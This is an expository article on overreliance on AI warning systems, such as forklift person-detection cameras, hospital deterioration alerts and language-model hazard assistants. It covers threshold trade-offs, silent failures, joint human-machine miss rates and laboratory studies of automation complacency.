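# Overreliance on AI Warning Systems and the Danger When They Fail

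## What AI warning systems do and how people come to depend on them

An AI warning system is software that monitors a place, a machine or a patient for signs of danger and alerts a person. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients whose condition may be getting worse, carmakers fit them to warn of collisions, and building firms mount them on heavy vehicles to detect people on foot. Unlike an automatic emergency brake, a warning system leaves the response to a person, such as a nurse or driver. Safety therefore depends on both the software and the person, who may check less carefully than they would without it. Overreliance means trusting the system's silence as a sign of safety more than its ability to detect danger justifies. If the system misses a danger, someone who has stopped checking may be worse off than someone who never had a warning system.

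### From camera to driver

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) receives reports of around 500 incidents a year involving moving forklifts, according to its *RR1084 Forklift truck reverse sensor systems assessment*. Forklift drivers often cannot see what is behind them. One remedy is a camera with software that detects people. In *Toolbox Spotter* (2021), Eiffert, Wendel and colleagues describe one such product from end to end. They work for Presien, the company that makes it. The product is several years old, but the way it turns images into alerts is still typical.

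A camera covers the blind spot and sends pictures to a small computer on the vehicle, which checks whether they are clear enough to use. A neural network, a program that has learned from thousands of labelled pictures instead of following written rules, then marks each part of the picture that may be a person and gives it a confidence score. The software tracks each mark from frame to frame. When the score passes a set threshold, the system sends an alert, unless the person is outside the zone the operator has drawn on a tablet. The alert is a two-second vibration in an armband; in early trials on building sites, users had found lights and sounds either too distracting or too easy to overlook. The driver may then brake, look round or carry on.

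When a worker is behind the machine, a vibration from the driver's armband is a hit and no vibration is a miss. A vibration with nobody there is a false alarm. *Prevention of Collisions Between Mobile Machinery and Pedestrian Workers* (Gauthier, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to suppliers, AI cameras sometimes mark traffic cones and fire hydrants as people. Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that produce an alert, so a system with 95 hits and 5 misses has a sensitivity of 95%. For most of a shift, the yard is empty and the armband is still, which feels exactly the same to the driver as a miss.

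### Why the threshold cannot fix everything

The operator of the Toolbox Spotter can adjust its alert threshold with a slider. Eiffert and colleagues tested three settings on 34 video clips from real sites, each about 20 seconds long. "Reactive" sends alerts on weaker evidence than "Default", and "Certain" requires stronger evidence.

| Setting | Share of appearances in single frames that the system detected | Share of detections that were really people | Share of people who set off an alert at some point |
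| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactive | 91% | 75% | 100% |
| Default | 82% | 84% | 100% |
| Certain | 73% | 90% | 97% |

False detections become rarer and missed frames more common as you go down the table. Every alarm that turns a graded signal into a yes or no has this threshold trade-off. The last column looks better than the first because a person walking past appears in many frames, and one good frame can be enough for an alert. Alerts also come later on the strict setting, "Certain", where the most common delay was about one second, compared with about 0.2 seconds on the two looser settings. A forklift at 8 km/h covers nearly 1.8 metres in the extra time.

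The company also ran a set of difficult clips, in which a human labeller had struggled to find the person at all. Here "Default" and "Reactive" each produced an alert for 53% of the people. Loosening the threshold did not bring in a single extra person, presumably because the network gave the others hardly any score to begin with. (All of this was recorded video. There was no driver in the test, so the figures describe the software and not the protection that a worker gets from it.)

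Because danger is rare, even an accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms, and lowering its threshold to miss fewer dangers adds more of them. Suppose a camera detects 99% of people behind a machine, raises a false alarm in 1% of the moments when nobody is there, and somebody is there in one moment out of a thousand. In 100,000 moments, the driver gets 99 real alerts and 999 false ones. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same argument about collision alarms in cars, where even a very good detector will mostly sound when no collision is coming. In a 2026 test of three camera systems that look for stopped vehicles on Florida motorways, *Evaluation of Machine Vision-Based Automated Detection of Freeway Incidents* reports false-alert rates of 29% to 50% in quiet periods and 44% to 79% at peak times, when stop-and-go traffic made detection harder.

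All seven suppliers that Gauthier and colleagues interviewed said too many alarms in the cab were the main reason customers ask for changes after installation. Some changes are harmless, such as switching on the rear camera only in reverse gear. But raising the alarm threshold or shrinking the detection zone makes the cab quieter partly by letting more real dangers pass without an alert.

### A miss, a silent failure and an outage

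A miss in normal operation is an isolated error by a system that is otherwise working as usual. For example, a worker steps half behind a pallet, the detection score falls just below the threshold, and the armband does not vibrate. The driver does not know about this miss but can know that misses happen, and roughly how often if someone has measured the system's sensitivity under similar conditions.

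When the system fails silently, the driver's knowledge of how well it works becomes outdated. Mud may cover the lens, or the job may move to a hall where everyone wears protective suits unlike anything in the training pictures. Sensitivity drops, perhaps to zero, and the armband stays still, just as it does when there is nothing to warn about. The system then misses repeatedly for the same reason, while the driver still judges it by how well it worked last week.

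An announced outage may disable detection as completely as an unannounced one, but the driver knows about it and can go back to the mirrors, ask a colleague to stand watch or stop the machine. The driver still loses the system's help and may have forgotten some of how to work without it.

The same fault can often be silent or announced, depending on the design. Suppliers told Gauthier and colleagues that some AI cameras take up to 30 seconds to start after the driver turns the key. A screen that shows "starting" tells the driver about this brief outage, whereas a blank armband leaves it silent during the first manoeuvre of the day. The Toolbox Spotter's check on picture quality is meant to announce failures that would otherwise be silent. Its notice appears on the tablet, though, and a driver who has learned to wait for the armband could easily overlook it. The check also cannot help when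 the picture is sharp but the network fails to detect the person in it.

### Detectors, scores and assistants

The forklift camera is one of several kinds of physical detectors, which register something already present. Ultrasonic sensors and radar react to almost any object in range, whether a person or a rack. Radio-tag systems detect only workers who wear a tag, so a visitor without one triggers no alert. AI cameras need a clear line of sight, but their main selling point is that they can tell people from objects.

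Predictive scores warn of something that has not happened yet. A deterioration alert in a hospital combines measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate the risk that a patient will become seriously ill, and notifies a nurse when the estimate crosses a threshold. *Smart Digital Monitoring Systems for Occupational Safety and Health*, from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes similar workplace systems, some with AI and some without, that measure fatigue or exposure to radiation and warn workers as they near a safety limit. These alerts are harder to check than a camera's. A driver can turn round and see whether anyone is there, but a nurse who treats a patient after an alert may never find out whether the patient would have got worse.

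The newest kind of warning system is an assistant built on a language model, the general-purpose system behind chatbots. Users expect it to point out hazards in a photograph, video or description. *LogiScope-VQA* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 such models on more than 10,000 questions about warehouse scenes, mostly from real surveillance cameras. The best, GPT-5.5 (newer models have since followed), answered 71% correctly. Ten students with no warehouse experience averaged 73%, and a logistics safety specialist got 95%. On questions about whether people were operating equipment properly, GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 80%. The overall score combines many kinds of question and does not measure sensitivity, so a warehouse manager cannot use it to work out how many hazards the model would miss.

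Warnings can also be lost when a language model relays them. *Situational perception in distracted driving* describes an assistant that collects findings from several sensors and data services and uses a language model to put them into words for the driver. Its developers count it as an error when the model invents a hazard that no sensor found or omits one that a sensor did find. If the model omits a hazard, the driver gets no warning of it even though the sensor worked. The driver may not notice the omission, because the assistant can still produce a fluent description of the road that leaves out, for example, a cyclist.

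### Trust is not the same as reliance

Researchers use several words for what goes on in the person, and everyday speech tends to run them together.

| Term | Meaning | Example with the forklift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | The user's belief that the system will do its job | The driver thinks the camera will catch anyone behind the truck. |
| Compliance | Acting as if there is danger when the system alerts | The armband vibrates and the driver brakes. |
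| Reliance | Acting as if there is no danger when the system is silent | The armband is still and the driver reverses. |
| Overreliance | Relying on silence more than the system's real sensitivity in that situation justifies | The driver reverses in thick fog without a look in the mirror. |
| Automation complacency | Checking the system, or the thing it watches, too little to catch its failures | The driver has not looked at the lens all week. |
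| Omission error | Failing to notice or act on a danger because the system gave no alert | The driver backs towards a crouching worker who was visible in the mirror. |

Trust is a belief and reliance is a behaviour, and one can occur without the other. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A driver who doubts the reversing camera may still rely on it when a lorry is waiting. A survey that asks drivers how much they trust the camera would miss this reliance.

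Overreliance also depends as much on the situation as on the person. A driver's habit of reversing quickly may be reasonable in clear daylight but reckless in fog, when the camera is less sensitive. Overreliance does not always lead to an omission error, because most of the time nobody is behind the truck. A driver can therefore overrely on the camera for years and have a clean record.

### Where the idea comes from

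Concern about overreliance on warning systems is older than AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants and flight decks, where automatic control had left people with the job of watching. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor the system instead. Bainbridge argued that operators would not notice if the alarm stopped working, because they do not effectively monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time.

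Bainbridge found problems with most of the obvious remedies. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engineers can add a display of the correct values, but operators will not watch it if failures are very rare. She recommended, among other things, "alarms on alarms" where necessary and automatic systems that "fail obviously" rather than silently. She also expected operators' unused skills to fade, leaving them out of practice just when they have to take over.

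In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its terms for overreliance on automation ("misuse") and neglect of it ("disuse"). They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which they attributed to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is. They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a task without regard to how this affects human performance. A remedy for misuse or disuse can make the other worse. For example, an alarm set to go off less often annoys fewer people but misses more dangers.

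Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention (*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, 2010). This makes complacency look less like laziness. A driver who is steering, watching the load and listening to the radio has to pay less attention to something, and the natural choice is the job a machine already covers.

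### What carries over to AI

Much of the evidence on overreliance comes from alarms with simple sensors and fixed rules. It is still relevant to AI because the driver is in the same situation, with occasional alerts, long silences, and other work to do. Bainbridge's argument doesn't depend on how the system works internally. If anything, it gets stronger as detectors improve, because users have little reason to keep checking a system that rarely fails.

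AI makes it harder for people to know where a warning system will fail. Older detectors also have blind spots, and HSE found that some arrangements of ultrasonic and radar sensors left gaps through which a pedestrian could approach a forklift undetected. But a fitter can find such a gap by walking around the truck, and it usually stays in the same place. Whether an AI camera detects a person depends on how closely they resemble the people in its training pictures, so it may miss a worker who is crouching or carrying a box. Gauthier and colleagues found that product specifications often omit the detection limits and how the maker trained the software.

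Taking more pictures does not necessarily keep a detector from missing someone. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues tested a detector meant to stop a robot arm when someone comes near. It missed about 25% of the people in a deliberately hard set of images. If each frame were an independent try, the chance of missing the same person nine times in a row would be about four in a million. But someone bending down to tie a shoe is bending down in all nine frames, so the errors share a cause and the chances can't be multiplied this way.

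Updates can also change which people a system detects without the driver noticing. Presien adds pictures from each new kind of site to its training data, and the suppliers Gauthier and colleagues interviewed count continuous improvement as a strength of AI cameras. Updates probably do improve detection on average. But a new version could detect more people overall and still miss people in a posture or type of clothing that the old version handled. The armband would feel no different, so the driver would keep relying on the system as much as the old version had justified.

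## Theory: when a warning system leaves its user worse off

A still armband is evidence that nobody is behind the forklift. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people walk behind the forklift, the system's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate (the share of safe moments in which it sends an alert). For example, a driver might reverse 100,000 times, with a person in the way 1 time in 1,000, using a camera with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

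| | Alert | Silence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person behind the truck | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Nobody there | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The chance of danger after silence is the 10 silent checks with a person there divided by all 94,915 silent checks, or about 1 in 9,500. (This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, done with counts.) Without the armband the chance was 1 in 1,000, so silence from a working camera is reassuring.

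Suppose the camera has failed and nobody has noticed. The system stays silent whether or not somebody is there, so the chance of danger after silence is still 1 in 1,000. A driver who reasons correctly from the published figures will calculate a chance of 1 in 9,500 and underestimate the danger by a factor of more than nine.

A careful driver would allow for this. If the camera is broken on 1 day in 20 without the driver noticing, the danger when it gives no warning averages about 1 in 6,600, and roughly a third of that danger falls on the days when the camera is broken.

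False alarms can help a driver notice that the camera has failed. The working camera in this example sends an alert about once in 20 checks, so it would stay silent for 100 checks in a row only about one time in 185. An attentive driver could take a long silence as a sign of a fault, though most would probably welcome the quiet without questioning it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 100 silent checks in a row are normal and don't suggest a fault. False alarms also don't help when the fault is partial, because a camera that no longer detects crouching people can still send alerts for traffic cones.

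### What people should do with an alert and with silence

The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reports an experiment in which students used a warning indicator during a task that resembled running a production line. They partly adjusted to the warnings' accuracy but kept responding to warnings that carried no information. The results hinted that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, one for alerts and one for silence.

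Meyer set out the theory in 2004, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance should follow the predictive value of an alert, the chance that the danger is real when the system alerts (1.8% in the table above), and reliance should follow the predictive value of silence, the chance that there is no danger when it is silent (99.99%). Someone who reasons well would treat the two separately, so a camera that gives false alarms all day could still deserve reliance when it is silent.

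People don't quite behave this way. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students look at blurred grids of digits and decide whether each contained a 3. A red or green light first showed them the system's verdict. Compliance with red was about the same whether green was right 75% or 95% of the time, as Meyer's theory predicts. But reliance on green did depend on how often red was right. When red was right only 75% of the time, the students did not rely on green at all, even though green was right 90% of the time.

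Half of these grids contained the target, and the students learned after each answer whether they had been right, so the result may not transfer to a yard where danger is rare and drivers get no such feedback. If it does transfer, the threshold trade-off becomes worse. A higher threshold removes false alarms and makes the remaining alerts more believable, so drivers may start to rely more on silence just as the system begins to miss more dangers.

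The same students would have scored better if they had just obeyed the lights. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a similar pattern in research on AI decision aids, where people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. Relying too little on a system also hurts performance, and a theory of overreliance has to account for that.

### The joint miss rate

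Predictive values describe a single check. Whether the system protects anyone depends on how many dangers get past both the system and the person. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked this out for radiologists who look for breast cancer with software that marks suspicious areas on the X-ray. Their reasoning needs three quantities, and a fourth for comparison:

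- *q* is the system's sensitivity.
- *a* is the person's miss rate after an alert, meaning the share of dangers with an alert that the person still fails to act on.
- *s* is the person's miss rate after silence.
- *h* is the unaided baseline, the miss rate of the same people with no warning system.

Out of all dangers, a share *q* sets off an alert, and the person misses a fraction *a* of those. The remaining 1 − *q* pass in silence, and the person misses a fraction *s* of those. So

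joint miss rate = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*s*

The system helps if this is lower than *h*. Rearranging gives *s* − *h* < *q*·(*s* − *a*). If people miss more after silence than after an alert, so that *s* is greater than *a*, the condition becomes

*q* > (*s* − *h*) / (*s* − *a*)

Suppose a driver misses 20% of people when working without a camera and 5% after an alert. The sensitivity the camera needs then depends on how far the driver's miss rate rises above 20% when the armband gives no alert.

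| Driver's miss rate after silence | Sensitivity at which the camera breaks even |
| --- | --- |
| 20% (no change) | 0% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% (never looks unless alerted) | 84% |

Under this condition, even a driver who has entirely stopped looking is better off with a camera that detects more than 84% of people. But no camera can meet the condition if the driver learns from constant false alarms to ignore the armband and *a* rises above the unaided baseline of 20%, because the required sensitivity then exceeds 100%.

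Even with perfect sensitivity, the joint miss rate is *a*, so, as Strigini and colleagues point out, further gains have to come from the person's response to alerts. During a silent failure, *q* drops to zero and the joint miss rate is *s*. A driver who misses 50% of people when the system is silent misses 50% overall during such a failure, compared with 20% for a colleague who never had a camera.

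### The case for imperfect systems

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even a mediocre AI can make people safer. A benchmark of laboratory safety had judged current language models unfit for use because they failed to identify more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that the benchmark tested the AI alone, whereas in a laboratory a hazard gets through only if the researcher and the AI both miss it. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 40%, and the misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. Tired people gain the most, because a night-shift researcher who misses half of all hazards alone would miss only 15% with the help of an AI that misses 30%.

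This calculation sets *a* to zero and *s* equal to *h*, which assumes that the researcher acts on every alert and looks just as carefully when the AI is silent. Suppose instead that the researcher's miss rate rises from 20% to 50% when the AI is silent. The joint miss rate is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so the AI provides no gain. If the researcher also fails to act on one alert in ten, the joint miss rate rises to 26%, which is worse than working alone.

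Radpour acknowledges this danger, and describes the most dangerous regime as one in which people defer uncritically and the errors become correlated. Radpour argues that an advisory AI makes errors largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. The 8% depends on this remaining true when people know the AI is there. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which decision support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. A large gain can therefore survive in practice, but an overall error rate cannot show what happened in the cases where the software gave no warning.

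### Hard for the machine, hard for the person

A person and an AI can tend to miss the same dangers even if the person looks as carefully as before. Someone in dark clothing at dusk, for example, is hard for both a driver and a camera to see. Suppose half of all dangers are easy to spot and half are hard. The person misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and the AI misses 10% and 70%. Their average miss rates are still 20% and 40%, but the share of dangers that both miss is 0.5% for the easy ones and 24.5% for the hard ones, which averages 12.5% instead of 8%.

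The difference of 4.5 percentage points is the covariance, which measures how far the same dangers tend to be hard for both the person and the AI. In Strigini and colleagues' general formula for two independent looks at the same case, the joint miss rate is the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance. The covariance can also be negative. If the averages stayed the same but the AI did well exactly where people do badly, the joint miss rate would be 3.5%.

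A designer can gain more by improving the software on difficult cases than on common ones. In an example with invented but realistic numbers, Strigini and colleagues divide mammograms into easy ones (90% of cancers in the field) and difficult ones (10%). Radiologists using the software miss 18.9% of cancers overall. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases by a factor of ten lowers this only to 18.7%, because radiologists do nearly as well on those cases when the software fails to mark the cancer. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%.

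Shared difficulty also makes overreliance hard to measure. In the dusk example, the person misses 20% of all dangers but 31% of those the AI missed, because those are mostly hard ones. Comparing only these two figures might suggest that the AI's silence had made the person careless. A fair test needs the same people to face the same dangers without the system.

Newer AI may add another kind of dependence. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that leave out safety-critical findings when assigned a different task, although they would otherwise report them. It describes the model's attention and the operator's as two gates in series whose failures compound. A high benchmark score raises the operator's trust without making the model better at reporting dangers outside its task.

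Agreement between the person and the machine doesn't prove much either. Ben Yaakov et al. review earlier research which found that people trust predictions from overlapping sources more, even though such predictions are often less accurate. A driver who glances back, sees nobody and feels no warning vibration may feel doubly sure that nobody is there, but at dusk poor light can make both checks fail.

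### Why silence makes people miss more

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) think the obvious explanation, that people get complacent, is too simple. Their paper, *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describes several other ways a warning system's silence can lead a person to miss a problem.

People who have a warning system may search less and never look at the part of the picture where the danger is, or they may look at it but judge it differently. A radiologist who might normally recall a patient over a faintly suspicious spot may instead wait to see whether the software marks it, and not recall the patient if it doesn't. Alberdi and colleagues call this a raised diagnostic threshold, and the radiologist need not be aware of it. Sometimes the misuse is explicit, and a radiologist who has already decided to recall a patient goes against the software's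 instructions by reversing that decision because it found nothing.

False alarms can do harm in a less obvious way, by taking up time. A radiologist who has to examine and dismiss each one has less time to search everything else. The radiologist could then miss more cancers without following any of the software's advice, and could even do worse on cases where the software was right.

In their own study of mammography, Alberdi and colleagues found that software reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others, and that the harmful effects could occur in people who said they distrusted the tool. Telling staff to trust a system less may therefore do little about *s*. Averaging can also hide such effects. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) warn in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* that common methods of assessment may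 miss cases where computer help makes decisions worse, so they re-examined data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms.

### Why experience does not correct trust

Users mostly can't learn a system's real sensitivity by working with it, because misses are too rare. In the table at the start of this section, the driver gets 4,995 false alarms and 10 misses over 100,000 checks, or about 500 false alarms for each miss. At 100 checks a shift, a miss occurs roughly once every 100 shifts. If the camera's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, a miss would occur once every 50 shifts, and no driver could tell the difference from experience.

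Drivers often don't notice even those few misses. A driver learns of one only by seeing the person anyway, hitting them, or hearing about it from someone else. If the worker steps aside in time, the check looks like any other safe one. A driver who has stopped looking back also no longer catches the camera's misses, so the habit removes the evidence that could correct it. Strigini and colleagues see the same problem in breast screening, where fewer than 1% of patients have cancer and the software misses few of those cancers. Radiologists may never see enough misses to notice that the miss rate has changed.

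A visible failure seems to make people start checking again. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which is about AI agents rather than warning systems, one participant recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist, and said the failure "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. A missed alert is harder to catch than a made-up citation because it gives the user nothing to look up.

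### When it is rational to check less

Suppose a check takes time and effort *c* and reliably finds the danger if there is one, and an accident does harm *L*, measured in the same units. Then the check is worth making when the chance of danger is greater than *c*/*L*. After silence from the working camera, that means the harm must be more than 9,500 times the effort of a check. If the camera has failed unnoticed, the threshold falls to 1,000 times. A user for whom the ratio lies between those two figures would be right to skip the check only if the camera is working, and has no way of telling whether it is.

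At two seconds each, 9,500 glances in the mirror take a forklift driver a little over five hours, and running someone over is far worse than losing five hours of work. So a driver who skips the mirror is overrelying on the camera, even if it is a good one. Getting out to walk round the truck takes much longer than a glance, and so does a nurse's full examination of a patient whose monitor shows nothing unusual. In those cases, the system may be meant to let people rely to some extent on the absence of a warning.

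The engineering psychologist Neville Moray used this kind of reasoning to object to calling operators complacent, which he argued blames them for what is often a fault of the tool. He proposed first working out how often an ideal observer would look, given the costs and the likely failures, and calling people complacent only if they look less often than that. Even an ideal observer would miss some failures because they happen between looks, so a miss alone does not prove complacency.

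The same approach applies to checks on the camera itself. Suppose silent failures occur at random at a rate *λ* per day and last until the next proper check, which costs *k*, and that each day with a failed camera adds *D* in expected accident costs. With checks every *T* days, a failure lasts *T*/2 days on average, as long as failures are rare. The daily cost is *k*/*T* + *λDT*/2, which is lowest at

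*T* = √(2*k* / *λD*)

Suppose a check costs £5 and each day with a failed camera adds £40. The best interval between checks is 5 days if the camera fails once in 100 days, and about 16 days if it fails once in 1,000. The more reliable camera is out of action less of the time (0.8% of days instead of 2.5%), but each failure lasts about eight days on average instead of two and a half. Failures last longer because it is sensible to check a reliable camera less often, even for a user who is not complacent.

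*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* gives a different answer. It considers a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and finds that the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others did, but they became more efficient with time, which does not fit the idea that they had grown complacent. The two models presumably disagree because they assume the ideal observer is minimizing different things. This is a difficulty for Moray's test, because researchers have to agree on what the ideal observer should minimize before they can call anyone complacent.

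*Looks Fine to Me* also suggests that people reduce their oversight partly on purpose. Participants adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But one admitted to being "more mindless" when rushed, even though being rushed doesn't make danger less likely.

Employers could pay people to keep looking, but the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply as errors get rarer. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes this finding from Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's work on staff who review AI output. In the simplest case, with a bonus for each error caught, a reviewer who finds one error in 100 checks needs a bonus that makes up for the effort of at least 100 checks. At one in 10,000, the bonus has to be a hundred times larger. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational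 manager might prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

### Fewer accidents, worse recoveries

Whether that manager is right depends on how often the system fails silently. Compare two cameras, both used by drivers who miss 20% of people unaided and 4% after an alert. One camera has higher sensitivity, and its drivers have come to rely on it more.

| Out of 1,000 people behind the truck | Ordinary camera | Better camera |
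| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Driver's miss rate after silence | 40% | 80% |
| People the camera misses | 200 | 50 |
| Of those, people the driver also misses | 80 | 40 |
| People the driver misses despite an alert | 32 | 38 |
| Total missed | 112 | 78 |
| Total missed during a silent failure | 400 | 800 |

The better camera prevents more accidents while it works, but drivers who use it spot only one in five of the people it misses, compared with three in five for drivers with the ordinary camera. An investigator who looked only at camera failures would correctly find that drivers with the better camera are alarmingly inattentive, but withdrawing that camera would lead to more accidents.

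If both cameras are out of action without anyone noticing during about 8% of dangers, they are equally safe, and above that rate the ordinary camera is safer. At about 17%, the better camera is no safer than having no camera, while the ordinary one reaches that point only at about 31%. Sensitivity measured on working equipment is therefore not enough to decide which camera to buy. The buyer also needs to know how often each one stops detecting without anyone noticing, and how well its users cope when it does.

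### Working faster and closer

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed number of dangers. But people may respond to a safety improvement by working faster or closer to the danger, which psychologists call risk compensation. A driver with a camera might reverse at 12 km/h instead of 8, or take a shortcut through an area where people are on foot.

The strongest version of this idea is the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. flyingpenguin's blog post *Risk Homeostasis and the Paradox of Warning* summarises the theory as holding that people who feel safer may cancel the improvement by taking more risk, and that real reductions come when people want to be safer. In the example above, drivers with the ordinary camera would have to meet nearly 1.8 times as many dangers to cancel its benefit. That is a large increase, and the formula gives no reason to expect people to stop at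 exactly that point. The post also objects that if a measure does reduce risk, people may reasonably choose to use some of the added safety to take more risk.

Risk compensation differs from overreliance in that a driver can know the camera's sensitivity exactly, keep using the mirror and still decide to go faster. But the two make each other worse, because a faster truck leaves less time to brake after an alert, which raises *a*, and less time to notice someone when no alert comes, which raises *s*. When the system fails silently, the driver keeps going faster without the protection that seemed to justify the higher speed.

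### AI omission trust

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an AI alert, or a low-risk result, as positive evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of what the user knows about the system's miss rate. Their example is an AI that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When it misses one of the other 5% and reports no findings, the radiologist looks less closely, and the hospital records the missed nodule as an ordinary human oversight.

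Karraz and Shahin compare the idea with five others, including alert fatigue and automation bias, which they define as overreliance on a recommendation that is present. They conclude that existing concepts provide no theory for cases where the system gives no warning. But Meyer's concept of reliance, which is not among the five, addresses exactly those cases, and Alberdi and colleagues had already linked undue reliance to omission errors in 2009.

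Parts of the definition also need tightening. Silence from a working system is evidence of safety, as the ninefold drop in the first example shows, so the mistake can only be giving it too much weight. Hospitals can log low-risk scores, which the paper counts as silence, so its claim that the harm leaves no trace of the AI because there was no output to log does not hold for those scores. In the paper's own example, a rule could also make the radiologist think independently first by requiring them to read every X-ray before seeing the AI's result, which is one of the two procedures that Strigini and colleagues described in 2003. The paper's argument that silence offers no point at which to apply such a rule is stronger for continuous monitoring, where a nurse or driver has no particular moment at which to stop and decide.

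The proposal does add the claim that people ignore the miss rate. Reliance in Meyer's sense may be too high, too low or about right, and should change when the system's sensitivity does, whereas AI omission trust, by definition, would not. Karraz and Shahin call it a conceptual idea that still needs validation, and a test would be simple to design. Researchers could tell one group of nurses that an alert misses 5% of deteriorating patients and another that it misses 30%, then count how often each group checks patients with no alert. If the second group checked more, Meyer's reliance would be enough to describe the nurses' behavior, but if both groups checked equally rarely, the new term would be justified.

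## Laboratory experiments with warnings that fail

Employers can rarely measure how many dangers people miss when a warning system gives no warning, or how many they would have missed without the system. When a trucking company installs warning cameras, for example, nobody records the dangers that both the camera and the driver miss, and once every truck has a camera, the company has no drivers without one for comparison. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when a danger appears and whether the system detects it, and can present the same dangers to a second group working without the system.

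### How researchers plant a failure

These experiments typically use a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. A student steers with a joystick, which takes constant attention, and must also press a button whenever a gauge drifts into a red zone. An automated aid monitors the gauges and announces each problem. The aid is usually right, but the experimenter sets it to miss a few problems that the gauges plainly show. Ideally, a control group does the same tasks without an aid.

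*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. The routine's sensitivity stayed high, stayed low, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant sensitivity were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine switched.

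Some of the constant routines performed poorly, so high sensitivity may not be necessary for complacency. Steady performance may be enough, even when it is bad. That would be hard to reconcile with any theory in which people simply learn how good a system is and check it accordingly.

When monitoring was the only task, people very efficiently caught the malfunctions that the automated routine missed, however sensitive it was. This result is a main piece of evidence for the view that complacency occurs only when other work competes for attention. But the experiment mainly compared two kinds of aid, and that comparison can't show whether either left people worse off than no aid.

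### Six events without an announcement

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made that comparison. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in all, such as a gauge in the red or a waypoint on the map. Half of the students had an aid that announced 94 of the events and did not announce the other six. For six of the 94, it gave a wrong instruction. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

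On the six silent events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Both groups had the same gauges in front of them, so the aid made people miss things they would otherwise have seen. (The report's discussion says the aided students caught 65% of these events, but its averages imply 59%, and the totals for all 100 events only add up with the lower figure.)

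The students guessed on average that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Although they believed it missed nearly one event in five, they still left the gauges unchecked often enough to miss four in ten of the unannounced events. Their steering was no better than the unaided group's, so any attention they saved on the gauges did not improve it. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility tended to miss more events.

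Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. The aid helped them on the many events that it announced correctly, and this outweighed the harm on the few where it failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the gap between the groups on those few events as cause for alarm about modern cockpit design.

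Oddly, the unaided students responded to 97% of the six planted events but got only 82% of the 88 ordinary ones right. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because any response to a planted event counted, even the wrong button. The planted events may also have been easier to notice, since only a third of them involved a single gauge, compared with more than half of all events.

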